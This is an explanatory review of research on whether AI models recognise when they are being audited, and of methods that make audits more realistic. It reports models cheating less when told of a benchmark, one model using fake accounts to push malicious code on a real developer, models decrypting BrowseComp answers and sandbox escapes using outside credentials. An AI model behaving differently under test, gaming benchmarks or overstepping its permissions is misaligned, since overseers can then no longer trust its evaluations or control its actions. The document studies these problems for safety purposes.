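The 96% figure doesn't show that the model can tell tests from use, because it might suspect a test just as often during ordinary work. Suppose a test and a real task are equally likely. If the model considers the possibility of a test in 96% of both, its suspicion doesn't help distinguish them. If it considers the possibility in only 10% of real tasks, its suspicion is correct about 91% of the time.

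To measure whether a model can tell an audit from real use, researchers show it a transcript of each and ask which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit. A model that couldn't tell them apart would have a rate of about 50%. For ordinary Petri audits, the rate was 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5. Comparing two transcripts on request is easier than becoming suspicious unprompted, so Ahlqvist and colleagues treat voiced suspicion as a lower bound on awareness and the ability to tell transcripts apart as closer to an upper bound.

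Anthropic also has an investigator review each audit with interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity. A judge then scores the findings from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of audits. The rate was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

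This measure nearly captures changes in behaviour, but cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how large the changes are, or whether they make the model look better or worse. To find out, a tester would have to compare the model's choice with what it would have done if it had not suspected a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

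### Acting differently because of a test

One way to measure the effect is to keep the task the same and change what the model is told about the situation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tests Claude Fable 5.2 this way. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The task was a *honeypot*, an environment with a tempting shortcut. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

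| Model | Took the shortcut, ordinary prompt | Took the shortcut, told of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Adding the line hardly changed how the earlier model behaved, but it reduced the newer one's cheating to about a fifth of its rate without the line. A tester who saw only the 7% would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats when nobody mentions a benchmark. The rate measured with the ordinary prompt might also be too low, since the model may have recognised some of those runs as tests.

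The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative. It covers one environment and one added line, chosen because that change had been the most informative in earlier work. The line may also have worked as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, which could reduce cheating even in a model whose behaviour did not depend on whether it was being tested. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, so its good behaviour in obvious honeypots did not extend to every kind of test.

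Another Anthropic method avoids the hint by leaving the prompt unchanged. As Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, researchers look for the model's internal representations of being tested, suppress them and study what the model then does. But the comparison depends on how well the researchers identify those representations, and suppressing them might disturb something else in the model.

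Without such comparisons, better test results are hard to interpret. Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test and exactly like Mythos 5 otherwise, recognising 92% of the scenarios would explain the whole improvement. That assumption is extreme, and Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, with a lower internal awareness score. Better training therefore probably explains part of the improvement, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

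In July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a hacking exercise for AISI that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated.

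The incident also shows that a model can mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

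Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in an audit as important evidence even if the target thought nothing was real. This seems right, since a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation may do the same in use. A target's recognition that it is being tested therefore weakens the evidence from a clean audit much more than the evidence from one that finds misbehaviour.

Models can also score better by recognising a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) documents that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. A tester who knew only the score would have overestimated the model's skill at searching.

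### Making audits harder to recognise

If the problem is that agents recognize generated tests, one response is to make the tests more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested two ways to do this. The first, *critique refinement*, uses more computation on each thing the auditor writes.

1. The auditor drafts its next message or simulated tool result.
2. A copy of the target criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look like real use.
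3. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target chooses whichever version looks more real.
4. The auditor revises the winner again, and the target's copy makes another choice.

In the main version, four drafts go through this process separately and the four winners then compete in a knockout. Each turn of the audit therefore requires 12 drafts and 11 comparisons.

The second technique, DISH, is for coding agents. These usually run inside a *harness*, a program such as Claude Code that supplies instructions and tools and passes messages back and forth. DISH runs the target inside the real harness and intercepts its messages, so the auditor no longer has to imitate the instructions and tool definitions.

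The table gives realism win rates. The general audits used 149 seeds, and the coding audits used 12 seeds and a rephrased version of each.

| Target | General audits, standard | General audits, critique refinement | Coding audits, standard | Coding audits, DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

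Critique refinement helped with every target, but no target came near 50%. DISH helped less, and only its gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. In the coding audits, combining DISH with critique refinement did better than either alone, reaching 9% for GPT-5.5.

Strange scenarios explain only part of the remaining gap. The researchers also began audits with the opening request from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, most of them presumably mundane, and compared each audit with the original session. Neither technique alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Even when the task was real, something in the simulated surroundings still made the audit recognizable.

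In the more realistic audits, average scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. These changes combine the effect of less suspicion with the effect of a different test, because the realistic audits also contained different temptations. In ordinary audits the harm was often explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the realistic ones it was part of routine work or introduced gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 more often went along. GPT-5.5's high scores had come largely from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits no longer created the situations that prompted them.

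Some audits also drifted from their purpose. When GPT-5.5 was the target, the score for following the seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5's critiques took the audit's purpose into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, so they more often steered the auditor towards realistic scenarios that tested something else.

The extra computation could instead be used for a longer search. When the researchers let the auditor take 235 turns, spread over several branches, the worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than critique refinement had found. But the most realistic branch for Sonnet 4.6 had a win rate of only 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds. Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely game evaluations, and they recommend the longer search for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in those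 models. They recommend the realistic audits for a developer who fears that a model is gaming evaluations.

Critique refinement gives the target some control over its own test, because copies of the target criticise the auditor's drafts and choose among them. A model that wanted to pass could favour scenarios in which it would behave well. The researchers saw no sign of this but did not investigate it.

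### How much depends on what the auditor knows

Slater and colleagues varied the material given to the auditor while keeping the target the same. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets, with about 20 audits for each combination. Some auditors received no extra material, while others could read a real software project for inspiration, or transcripts of the target taking a benchmark related to the behaviour under study.

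The clearest effects were on *reward hacking*, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Software project | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
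| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's score as a target ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, although the model itself had not changed. A developer who used GPT-5.6 Sol with no extra material would have seen a score of 1.7 and might reasonably have concluded that Grok 4.5 rarely cheats. In terms of the regret bounds, the generator was imperfect by at least 4.4 points, and the developer could not have learned this from the original audit.

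The auditor had received the benchmark's abstract along with the transcripts, and in a follow-up experiment the abstract alone produced most of the increase. This suggests that the increase came mainly from the abstract rather than from what the transcripts showed about the target's habits. The abstract probably gave the auditor a clearer idea of what reward hacking is and how to provoke it. When the auditor was given another study's description of the same behaviour, the transcripts made no difference.

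The software project's effect was more robust, recurring in three of the four pairs with the other study's scenarios and materials. A real project may lower scores because it restricts what the auditor can invent, or because targets cheat less when the work looks real, perhaps because workarounds seem more acceptable on a toy problem. In the two pairs where the project clearly lowered the scores, it also raised the judges' realism ratings, from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

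Neither kind of material consistently affected two other behaviours, complying with harmful instructions and supporting a bad code change under pressure. The experiments covered only coding tasks and a few models, so the specific numbers may not hold in other audits. Slater and colleagues suggest trying several auditor models before relying on a result.

### Whether realism can keep up with the models

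One reason for optimism is that realism can now be measured and that more computation improves it. Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran an earlier version of critique refinement with 11 rounds of revision, a stronger auditor and three Claude models of differing capability. The table gives average scores for voiced suspicion as percentages of the judge's scale.

| Target | Realism win rate, standard | Realism win rate, refined | Voiced suspicion, standard | Voiced suspicion, refined |
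|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% | 24% | 2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% | 13% | 2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% | 19% | under 1% |

Audits can also reuse real conversations instead of imitating them. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work at OpenAI that takes the openings of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model continue them. Models showed suspicion of being tested about as rarely as they do in ordinary use. This method is promising for common situations, but testers can replay only situations that appear in the records. Rare opportunities for serious harm, which are often the distinguishing levels, may be missing.

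The same table supports a more pessimistic view. Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three models, was by far the hardest to fool, and its win rate after 11 rounds of revision was slightly below Sonnet 4.6's with none. It almost stopped voicing suspicion but could still pick out the audit in about nine pairs out of ten. A developer who tracked only what the model said would have concluded that the problem was solved. The win rate is an imperfect measure too. Haiku 4.5 ranked simulations as more realistic than real transcripts two-thirds of the time, so it was judging something other than authenticity.

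AISI's recent testing also gives reason for pessimism. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. Those properties concern oversight in general, so the finding is only indirect evidence about realism.

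The pessimists have the stronger argument for now, because the most capable models in these experiments were usually the hardest to fool. But tests would still be informative if models behaved the same way whether or not they recognised them. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its constitution, and cheema calls it *evaluation invariance*. A developer can test for it by changing what the model believes about its situation, as in the Fable experiment. In the one environment tested, Fable 5.2's failure rate changed by 27 percentage points. If the rate never changed by more than two points, a clean audit would mean much the same whether or not the model recognised the test.
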